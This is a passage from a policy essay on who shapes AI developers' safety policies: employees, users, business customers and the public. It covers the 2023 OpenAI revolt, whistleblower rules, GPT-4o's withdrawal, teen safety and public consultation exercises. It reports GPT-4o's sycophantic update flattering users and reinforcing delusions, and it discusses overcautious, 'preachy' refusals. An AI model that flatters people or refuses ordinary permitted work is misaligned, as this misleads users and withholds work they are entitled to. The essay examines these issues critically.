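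A separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the protection that Californians already have. It was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and would set federal safety rules for frontier developers. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to one sponsor's office, the bill would federalise state frontier safety laws, including California's. If Congress replaced SB 53 without keeping its whistleblower section, some employees would lose protection until a law like Grassley's passed.

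### The 2023 revolt at OpenAI

Employees have had their greatest effect by acting together. On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving no examples. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft had offered them jobs, which made the threat credible. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had supported the dismissal as a director. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

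On a favourable reading, the employees corrected a serious mistake. They had worked with Altman and could judge his leadership, while the directors could not or would not explain their decision. If the staff had left, much of OpenAI's expertise would have gone to Microsoft, which no nonprofit controls. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because trust had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety. It also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

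On a less favourable reading, employees with a financial stake overrode the board, the only body with a duty to put humanity ahead of investors. Many expected to sell shares in a planned deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the revolt protected Altman from the directors responsible for overseeing him.

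The letter fits both readings. Its signers complained that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that letting the company collapse would be "consistent with the mission". An employee could have found this reckless out of concern for humanity, for colleagues or for the value of shares, and a list of names doesn't show which. Some may also have signed because nearly everyone around them had. But the signers' demands concerned who ran the company, not how it tested models or when it released them. The revolt therefore shows that employees can defeat a board, but not that they would use this power to make a safety policy stricter.

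### Non-disparagement terms and the Right to Warn

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. After the press coverage, OpenAI released most former employees from the promise.

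In July, whistleblowers took the dispute to the SEC, complaining that OpenAI's agreements could penalise staff for raising concerns with federal authorities and required them to give up their right to whistleblower payments. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* summarised the Washington Post's report of the complaint.

Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who published the open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" in June 2024. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prohibited criticism about risks. According to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections*, they also asked for an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and other suitable bodies, for a culture that accepted open criticism, and for no retaliation against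 people who went public.

Some company policies now match the letter's requests. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms that would discourage employees from raising safety concerns in public, and not to hide the existence of such terms. OpenAI and Anthropic both have anonymous reporting channels. The letter may have contributed to these policies, but OpenAI says its anonymous line dates from April 2024, two months before the letter appeared.

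The request for freedom to go public has had less success. Employees may express an opinion about a risk, but both California's law and OpenAI's policy mainly protect disclosures of confidential information to authorities or within the company. According to an appendix to OpenAI's policy, European Union law may protect public disclosure if an earlier report did not lead to appropriate action in time. It may also protect employees who reasonably believe that the public faces an imminent or obvious danger, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or to someone hiding or destroying evidence.

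### Letters on military use and on the pace of development

Employees have also organised over what their companies sell to armed forces. Developers usually cover these sales in usage rules and contracts rather than safety policies, but employees' letters show how much staff can influence a decision with money at stake. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI weapons. It removed that restriction in 2025.

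In February 2026, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models, several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse to let the military use the companies' models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days. Altman said the agreement respected the same limits, and OpenAI tightened its wording on surveillance after employees and others criticised it.

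Hundreds of Google employees asked their chief executive in April to refuse classified military work, but Google signed a classified agreement with the Pentagon that same week. Their request achieved less than the 2018 letter, perhaps partly because the Pentagon can now choose among several capable developers, so a company that refuses a contract expects a rival to take it.

Competition may also explain why the largest letter of 2026 was addressed to the United States government rather than to employers. A company may lose business to its rivals if it slows down alone, but a law can slow all of them together. In the July letter, titled "Pacing the Frontier", employees petitioned the government to regulate the industry. Washenko (2026), in *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, reported signers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. More than 1,100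 people had signed when it appeared, and the total later reached 1,386.

The number of signers is large for a public appeal by people who depend on the industry for their income, but it is a small fraction of these companies' workforce. Google alone employs well over 100,000 people. Most of them don't work on frontier models, so the share of safety researchers who signed would be more informative. Unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to leave in 2023, the signers didn't say they would leave if the government ignored them.

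It is too early to credit the letter with a change in the law. Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act five days before Washenko's report, and its sponsor was still hoping for a first hearing in November. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress, but people other than employees were also urging him to do so.

### Resignation

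Some employees decide they can achieve more by leaving. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that he said the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and that a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, so he gave up money he would have received by staying. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right about the danger.

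Leaving allowed Coxon to speak more freely and drew attention that an internal memo would not have received. But he lost access to new information, his part in internal reviews and any influence he had over colleagues. Hirschman noted that leaving does not protect people from an organisation whose effects reach everyone, so a researcher who leaves Anthropic remains exposed to whatever its models do.

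Anthropic has not attributed any change in its safety policy to Coxon's departure. A single resignation puts little pressure on a developer that can hire a replacement, unless it persuades colleagues, customers or lawmakers to act. Losing a whole team or its leaders puts more pressure on it. In May 2024, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, left the company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee, which has since gained the power to delay releases. The timing suggests that the departures influenced the board's decision, but OpenAI was also starting to train a new model and facing wider criticism.

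Resignation may have had its largest effect through Anthropic. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded the company in 2021, partly because they disagreed about safety. Two years later it published the first safety policy, and OpenAI and Google followed with their own. METR's work on the idea and government pressure also contributed, but people who had left a developer influenced the whole industry. They did so by running a competitor, which few employees can do.

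### Effects on safety policies

Employees' clearest victories have been over who leads the company and what they may say about it. No public record shows that employees who disagreed with management made a developer adopt a stricter threshold or restore a safety commitment it had dropped. Anthropic had a reporting channel for staff when it removed its general pledge to pause, and OpenAI had one when it missed the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

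The public record probably understates employees' influence. If a researcher persuades a manager to delay a release, neither has much reason to publicise it, whereas employees write open letters and resign in protest mostly when private persuasion has failed. Employees also draft the policies, run the tests and criticise draft Risk Reports. Their expertise can shape a threshold before executives approve it, but managers can remove this influence by assigning the work to someone else.

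Developers could make this influence easier to assess by publishing how many safety concerns employees raised each year, how many led to a change, and how many of the employees who raised them later reported retaliation. AIWI has asked companies for such figures. Anthropic already compiles some of them for its quarterly board updates, and could release totals without identifying anyone or revealing what a model can do.

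## Users and business customers

An AI developer has far more users than employees, and few users ever deal with the people who write its safety policy. The usual account of what a company owes its customers is based on exchange. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman wrote that both sides gain from a transaction as long as it is voluntary and informed. On this view, a company must describe its product honestly and leave customers free to refuse it. It doesn't have to give them a say in how it makes the product, because they can protect themselves by buying something else.

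The argument works well for a product like a pair of shoes. Whether it works for an AI model depends on whether users can know the risks, whether they can stop using it, and whether other people bear the risks that users accept.

### The limits of consent

Users often cannot know the risks because the developer doesn't know them either. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had no specific test for this behaviour before the launch and included too little about the update in its release notes. Even a customer who had read everything OpenAI published would not have known what the update did.

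Users may not know which model is answering them. In September 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT could move a sensitive conversation to another model partway through, regardless of which model the user had chosen. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) reports that this became one of the grievances of GPT-4o's supporters. The switch may well protect someone in distress, but it happens without the user's consent if they don't know about it.

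Most ChatGPT users can probably cancel and switch to a similar product without much trouble, but a small minority find it hard to leave. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts protesting GPT-4o's removal in August 2025. Some of the writers had built their work around how the model behaved. Others had a companion with a name and a personality that, as they saw it, existed only in GPT-4o, so they could not take it to another company. Using Hirschman's terms, Lai argues that they protested ("voice") because leaving ("exit") seemed impossible to them. The people who cannot leave are also the ones a harmful change would affect most.

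Even users who buy a service voluntarily and with full information can accept its risks only for themselves. A criminal who agrees to ChatGPT's terms of service cannot consent on behalf of the hospital he attacks. The severe risks covered by developers' safety policies fall largely on such third parties, so users' consent cannot justify those risks.

### Refusals and ratings

Users may have good reasons to want fewer refusals. A hospital's security engineer might ask a model for code that exploits a flaw so that she can test a repair, and a refusal delays her work. The same code would help someone planning to attack the hospital, and the developer often cannot tell which of them is asking. Users notice refusals but almost never see the harm they prevent. If users voted on how often a model should refuse, they would probably choose a rate too low to protect everyone else.

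OpenAI (2026) promised in January to reduce "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses" after users complained. Some refusals are surely unnecessary, but complaints alone don't show which ones. Other limits are much easier to defend. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a tool to detect abuse images and measures to interrupt harmful behaviour. Both restrict some users to protect children who may never have used ChatGPT.

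What users like can also be bad for them, as happened with the April 2025 update. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, the company scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

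OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, while some of its expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company went with the users' response and launched the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release and called the launch "the wrong call". It has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when user tests look good. Thumbs-up ratings are a small form of participation, and in this case combining them made the product less safe for the users who gave them.

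### The withdrawal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. The next day Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers (Willison, 2025). Within a week the model was available by default to all paying users, and Altman pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat. He also said OpenAI had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, 2025).

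The protesters wanted the model back, and many also wanted a right to choose. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Posts that described OpenAI as forcing the change on people were more than three times as likely as most others to contain demands for rights or a say, although only 31 posts used such strong language. Wu's much larger set of 61,846 posts runs to March 2026. Among those that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 29% cited users' rights, and 28% said that nothing else was equivalent. Lai and Wu both searched for posts with the movement's hashtag, so their results describe committed supporters and not ChatGPT's users in general.

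The safety concern was that GPT-4o encouraged unhealthy dependence and could reinforce delusions. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement in this respect. When it restored GPT-4o at subscribers' request, it was therefore bringing back a product it considered worse for some of them. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, which makes the attachment itself a safety problem. The warning is plausible, but a company could use it to dismiss any objection from a devoted user. Someone who lost a tool in the middle of a project had reason to complain whether or not they were attached to the model.

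OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after 15 days' notice. It said that newer models offered the warmth users had missed and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. A Wall Street Journal report reprinted in To Vima pointed out that this could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. The figure was low partly because OpenAI offered the model only to paying users, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. The same report said that officials had also justified the retirement in internal meetings by saying they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain.

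Supporters protested again, and Wu found that they posted even more in February than in August. Fortune (2026) reported that thousands of messages about GPT-4o arrived during a live podcast with Altman. OpenAI did not reverse its decision, so the volume of complaints cannot explain why the first protest succeeded. In August the removal had been sudden, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reported that subscribers were cancelling. By February most users had moved to newer models. In the salience model's terms, users acting together briefly had power that a single subscriber lacks, but too few supporters remained to keep it.

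The users' victory lasted six months. It was about which product they could buy and did not involve the Preparedness Framework, which does not track emotional dependence.

### Teenagers and people in distress

Consent is a weak justification for exposing children, or adults in a mental health crisis, to risk. To protect these groups, OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and later began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which has tighter limits on topics such as self-harm and eating disorders and is not allowed to suggest that it has feelings for the user.

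Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the teen version of ChatGPT proves OpenAI could make the adult version safer and chooses not to. OpenAI can reply that adults have a stronger claim to decide for themselves, but this is a poor answer for an adult in crisis. However, when the child-safety non-profit Common Sense Media tested the teen version in October, it found failures in five key areas and rated it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

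OpenAI also has a council of outside specialists, whom it chose from fields such as psychology and psychiatry. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the council's role as advising and asking questions, and states, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". Some members had already advised on which parental controls to build first, and their comments changed the tone of the messages that ChatGPT sends to parents. However, the members have no veto, and OpenAI has not promised to respond formally to their objections.

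Hours after OpenAI introduced the council in October 2025, Altman announced a plan to let verified adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reported. In January the members unanimously opposed this "adult mode", fearing that it would make some users emotionally dependent and that minors would get access. OpenAI told them it was going ahead anyway, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*, another Wall Street Journal reprint.

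Evidence supported the fear about minors. At one point OpenAI's age-prediction system mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time, which would be about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18. Some OpenAI staff worried that a ban on erotica would repeat the logic of old taboos, such as those on gay and transgender subjects, and adults have an interest in making their own choices. But adults who consent to erotic chats do not consent on behalf of minors whom the system mistakes for adults.

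OpenAI put adult mode on hold indefinitely in March 2026, two months after overruling the council's objections to it. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the company did so to focus on other products. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports resistance from staff and investors, and a wish to study emotional attachment first. The council may have influenced the staff who objected, but neither article credits it with the decision.

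### Lawsuits by users and their families

A lawsuit gives users a say after harm has happened. It can force a company to hand over internal documents and pay damages, and the risk of more suits gives the company a reason to change its product. By February 2026, a California judge had combined thirteen suits over harm from ChatGPT into one case (Keegan, in *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy that was hard to control*). Several accuse OpenAI of causing wrongful death. Critics of GPT-4o have also linked it to a murder. If they are right, even a risk that seems to affect only the user can harm other people.

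Developers changed several product rules after families sued:

- The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself, sued Character.AI, alleging that one of its chatbots had prompted him to do it. The company later stopped teenagers from having open-ended chats, and it settled the case.
- The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in late August 2025. Within about a week OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model, and it released parental controls the following month.
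- OpenAI retired GPT-4o while suits about the model were pending.

The order of events doesn't prove that the suits caused the changes. A week is a short time to design a routing system, so OpenAI had probably started before the Raines sued. Character.AI was also facing questions from the Federal Trade Commission about its chatbots' effects on children. In GPT-4o's case, the reported internal meetings are better evidence than the timing that harm influenced the decision, but officials would have made the same choice whether they feared more lawsuits or simply wanted to prevent more harm. Internal documents from before and after a suit could help to separate these motives. A trial might make these documents public, but a settlement usually keeps them private.

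Lawsuits also suit cases where a family can identify the victim, the product and the conversations that preceded a death. Lawsuits work much less well for the disasters that safety policies cover, where the damages could exceed everything the developer owns and no payment could make up for the loss.

### Business customers and cloud partners

An individual who signs up for ChatGPT must accept OpenAI's standard terms, while a large company can negotiate over price, security, notice of changes and liability. Cloud partners, which supply computing power or sell a developer's models to their own customers, may have even more leverage because they would be hard to replace. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it protected some customers from disruption more than others.

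| Customer | August 2025 | February 2026 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Lost GPT-4o and did not regain it | Still had no access |
| Individual subscribers | Lost it and regained it within days | Lost it on 13 February |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | Had it by default within a week | Kept it until 3 April in Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for particular tasks |
| Companies building on OpenAI's models through its programming interface | Never lost it | Kept a fixed version from November 2024, but lost the one that tracked ChatGPT on 17 February |

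OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gave organisations about seven weeks more access than individuals. Enterprise and Edu customers can also temporarily switch on some older models while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. These are general terms, so they show which customers OpenAI wants to keep rather than what any one customer won by bargaining. They also concern how long a model stays available, not how safe it has to be.

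AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on OpenAI's models, helped bring about a safety rule, although the business customer behind it had not asked for one. In early 2021 OpenAI's executives noticed that much of the game's traffic was sexual. The game sometimes introduced violent sexual exploitation that the player had not requested. OpenAI removed AI Dungeon from its platform, and later that year its safety staff wrote the company's first ban on erotic content. A large contract does not guarantee influence over a product either. OpenAI closed its video app Sora in March 2026 even though this ended a $1 billion partnership with Disney.

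The terms on GPT-4o, the removal of AI Dungeon and the closure of Sora do not show a commercial customer or cloud partner persuading a developer to add, weaken or drop a safety commitment. The US military has openly pressed developers over their usage limits, but it has a government's powers as well as a customer's. A private company could have won a concession without outsiders knowing, because contracts with developers are usually confidential.

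Even an influential customer would not necessarily use that influence for the public's benefit. A bank that builds a service on a model has a strong interest in the model's reliability and in keeping its customers' data secure. It has much less reason to pay for safeguards against biological weapons, and it may want fewer refusals and an earlier release for the same reasons as other users.

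## The public

Most of the people a dangerous AI model could harm neither work for its developer nor pay for its products. If criminals used the model to shut down a hospital, the patients there might never have heard of the developer. It is hard to justify giving these patients a part in the developer's decisions using stakeholder theory, because many of the theory's arguments are based on what people have contributed or agreed to. Democratic theory has a more direct argument, based on how a decision affects people's lives.

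### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to a basic intuition that people should want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, since without one they are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can barely control. Set out in steps, the argument is:

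1. People have an interest in controlling, at least in part, the decisions that significantly affect their lives.
2. A say in a decision gives them some control over it.
3. Nobody's interests count for less because of where they live or whether they deal with whoever is deciding.
4. Therefore everyone whom a decision significantly affects should have a say in it.

The third premise makes the principle radical. Elections give a say to the citizens of a territory, and company law gives one to shareholders. In their introduction to a volume of essays on the principle, Fung and Gray describe people who feel profoundly affected by a democracy's decisions but have no democratic way to influence it, because it is organised by territory. For example, a Kenyan whose local hospital could be attacked with an American AI model has no vote in the company that developed the model or in the country that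 regulates the company.

In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) found that the principle of including everyone affected by a decision is circular. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which can't be settled until we know who takes part. For example, if a developer releases a model that is very good at finding software flaws, hospital patients may be harmed, while a delay may harm businesses that would have used the model to repair their systems.

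Goodin's solution was to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. The possible outcomes depend on which options the group discusses, and a different group might have discussed others, such as never building the model, so Goodin counted every option that could have come up. On this reading, the principle gives almost everyone a vote on almost everything. Where that is impractical, he suggested that a group might instead limit what it does to outsiders or compensate them.

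Some critics agree that this is the only coherent reading and conclude that the principle has failed, because philosophers wanted it to separate one decision-making group from another. The political scientist Robert Dahl preferred to include only people whose interests are significantly affected. This is more practical, but somebody has to decide what counts as significant, and a developer making that decision would have a reason to set a high threshold.

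Robert Nozick, a philosopher who defended strong individual rights, objected that being affected by a decision is not enough to give someone a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her answer affects all of them deeply, but they have no right to vote on whom she marries. A defender of the principle can answer that none of the men had a claim to marry her, whereas people do have a claim not to be put in serious danger. The principle then covers fewer decisions, mainly those that expose people to harm they have a right to be protected from, but it still covers decisions about how dangerous a model may be.

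People also disagree about whether everyone should have an equal say. If people get a say because their interests are at stake, those with more at stake seem to deserve more of a say. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby discuss a rule that weights each vote by how much the decision affects the voter. They also discuss one that gives everyone the same total voting power to divide among decisions as they like. Under the second rule, a patient who depends on a hospital ventilator could use all her voting power on cyberattack thresholds and none on how polite a chatbot should be.

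### Applying the principle to a risk threshold

Developers have to choose how likely a catastrophe may be before they hold a model back, and this is the kind of decision the public would be making. In a hypothetical case, a developer could accept either a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance each year that its model helps to cause a pandemic killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100 a year under the looser limit and 1 a year under the stricter one. If twelve developers each took the looser limit and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one such pandemic would be about 1 in 830 a year.

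The stricter limit might also harm patients by delaying a model that could help researchers find a drug for them. A fair procedure would have to include these patients along with the people who fear the pandemic.

Because a pandemic could reach almost anyone, the wide reading of the principle accurately describes who bears the risk. Consulting the whole world is therefore much less absurd here than it would be for most decisions. Goodin's conclusion looks like an objection to the principle because, in those other cases, consulting everyone would be absurd.

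The principle doesn't specify how people should have a say. Goodin asked whether they should express opinions, vote or deliberate together, and in what combination. In *Democratically Binding* (2011), he argued that an ideal world need not limit who can vote, but should still limit what they can vote on. Billions of people cannot discuss a threshold with each other, so in practice a sample or a representative would have to do it for them.

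### Expertise, secrecy and speed

A threshold depends on an estimate of how likely harm is and on a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. Specialists have a large advantage in making the estimate, since few people could judge whether a laboratory test measures how much a model would help someone make a pathogen. Developers can object on these grounds that the public lacks the knowledge to set a threshold, but specialists have a much smaller advantage in judging what risk other people should bear.

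Britain separated these tasks for nuclear power. After a public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the inspector recommended in 1987 that the safety regulator publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. The regulator published them in 1988, invited comments and issued a revised version in 1992. Its upper limit for a member of the public was a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year from a large industrial plant, a figure people could object to without knowing how to design a reactor.

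AI developers have not given the public a comparable figure. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies for SaferAI, a French non-profit. They found that none expressed the acceptable level of risk as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defines severe harm in numbers, but Stelling and colleagues could not tell what probability of such harm the company would accept.

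A critic can reply that the estimate and the judgment are hard to separate for AI. There is no long record of accidents to learn from, so one expert's estimate may be a hundred times another's, and deciding which to rely on is partly a decision about how cautious to be. The psychologist Paul Slovic found that people tend to fear unfamiliar and catastrophic dangers more than the expected number of deaths alone would suggest. Someone may reasonably think that a million deaths in one involuntary disaster are worse than a million scattered deaths from risks that people chose. But this tendency means that the public's answer will depend heavily on how the question describes the danger.

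The secrecy objection is strong for the tests themselves, which could be dangerous to publish, but weak for risk limits, because knowing the chance of catastrophe that a company will accept would barely help an attacker. If participants did need secret evidence, a small panel could review it in confidence. The panel could then not fully explain its reasons to everyone else, so the public would have to trust the panel much as it now has to trust the company.

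Developers release models every few months and sometimes have to react within hours, so speed matters. Collecting the public's views can be quick. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, gathered the views of 1,000 Americans in two weeks for *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Serious deliberation takes longer, and a developer could not wait for it in an emergency, such as when its agents are attacking another company's servers.

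A rule requiring developers to consult the public only before loosening a limit would answer much of this objection, because a developer could still pause or tighten a safeguard at once without asking anybody. Anthropic's decision to drop its general pledge to pause was not an emergency, so the company could have spent a few weeks consulting the public. However, a limit that the public set earlier may not cover a danger that nobody had thought of, and an urgent change may loosen one protection while tightening another.

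### What practitioners said in 2022 and 2023

The best-known study of how AI companies involve the public, *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It is based on interviews with 12 people who worked in North America or Europe, conducted between September 2022 and January 2023 for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Nine worked at AI companies, and three were outside experts on participation.

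The researchers found scattered projects that gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies. Interviewees could usually name ways of involving the public but had rarely used them. The method they mentioned most often was consulting people outside the company, who were generally specialists and not members of the public. The interviewees described several obstacles:

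- Participation costs time and money, and many practitioners had no training in working with community groups.
- Nobody clearly had the job of organising it, so individual enthusiasts worked without much contact with each other.
- Companies had little reason to publish what they learned, which one interviewee thought competitors could use.
- A general-purpose model has so many uses that participants found it hard to discuss its effects.

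Some interviewees worried about "participation washing", which means claiming to share power with participants who have none, or exploiting their unpaid work in the name of inclusion. One recalled a project in which the company sent the team back to get a different answer from participants. The same person described colleagues who treated a conversation with a few Black people as proof that a product was fair. Both accounts come from one person, but if a company can repeat an exercise until it likes the result, the participants have no influence over the decision.

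The sample probably made the companies look more active than they were, because Groves and colleagues recruited many people with a known interest in participation. They sent 47 personal invitations, and burnout was among the reasons people gave for declining. On the other hand, interviewees may not have mentioned projects their employers considered confidential.

Later in 2023, Fernando Delgado and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI design more broadly, based on published projects and another 12 interviews. They found that most projects consulted people about narrow matters and seldom let them decide anything important. Both studies came too early to assess the larger exercises that developers began running that year.

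Consulting the public about general-purpose models may be easier when the subject is catastrophic risk. Discussing everything a chatbot might do for everyone is hard, but people can readily imagine a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a week and say what they would give up to make one less likely.

### The developers' own exercises

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have run or funded exercises to gather the public's views on AI. The table lists the main ones.

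| Exercise | Participants | Question | Method of combining answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 (Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project) | 1,002 American adults | Which rules should a chatbot follow? | Kept statements that both main opinion groups supported | A research model, and later one new principle for Claude |
| Participatory AI Risk Prioritization, June 2023 (the Collective Intelligence Project, with OpenAI) | 1,000 Americans | What should people make sure of to keep AI safe for the public? | Votes between pairs of statements | Six recommendations and a response from OpenAI |
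| Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 (OpenAI) | Ten teams, which recruited their own participants | Different for each team | Different for each team | A new team at OpenAI to continue the work |
| Community Forum on generative AI, 2023 (Meta, with Stanford University) | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | What principles should guide chatbots? | Polls before and after discussion | Published results that did not bind Meta |
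| Collective alignment, 2025 (OpenAI) | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Which of four answers is best? | Comparison with OpenAI's own rules | Some changes to those rules |

Collective Constitutional AI was an experiment that built on the way Anthropic trains its models. During training, an AI model judges answers against a constitution, a list of written principles, so that answers that fit the principles become more likely. Anthropic normally wrote the constitution itself, but for this experiment it invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023).

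*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which members of the public voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave and could then add their own. A survey company recruited adults who roughly matched the American population by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match them by race. The organisers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such people had given poor data in a trial. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After moderation, 275 statements remained.

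Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. The organisers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

*score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B*

Suppose group A has 900 members and group B has 100. If 95% of A and 30% of B support a statement, 88.5% of all participants support it. But multiplying the two groups' support rates gives a score of only about 0.29 (0.95 × 0.30), and the cut-off was about 0.72, so the organisers would reject it. The method keeps a large group from overruling a small one. It would work badly for setting a risk threshold because it discards the issues people disagree on most, and somebody still has to choose a limit when people disagree.

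The resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's own constitution, and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. Several of the researchers worked at Anthropic, but they published their data for others to check. The model was an experiment, but in March 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

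OpenAI chose the ten Democratic Inputs teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to design and test a democratic way of setting rules for AI. It suggested questions for the teams to use, such as how far users should be able to personalise an assistant. OpenAI said at the start that the results would not bind its decisions.

Meta's forum used deliberative polling, in which participants answered a questionnaire, read balanced briefing material, discussed it in small groups, questioned experts and answered the questionnaire again. Afterward, majorities in each country accepted chatbots that use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users know about it. A second forum in 2024 asked people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents.

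OpenAI's 2025 exercise came closest to changing a developer's working rules. It concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. They had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreed most over political, sexual and graphic content and over criticism of pseudoscience.

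The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it looks. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doing the ranking had already learned from human preference data, which may have made its rankings match people's views better than the written rules do. Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed amendments, and after an internal review OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

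There was a good argument for not simply following the rankings in the internal review. Participants had judged each answer separately, without considering, for example, how permitting erotica might affect children. Reviewers could weigh such effects, but the public had no part at this stage.

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers released more data from the same participants, who had also rated ready-made criteria for judging the answers to each prompt and could add their own. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) removed unusable criteria, which left about 15,000 for 986 prompts. They tested these with 982 people, including 297 new participants. When one answer scored higher than another on the criteria, people preferred it a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The criteria therefore predict preferences only modestly, and Hitzig and colleagues present them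 as a research tool that does not represent OpenAI's views. In March 2026 OpenAI said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### What the exercises did not ask

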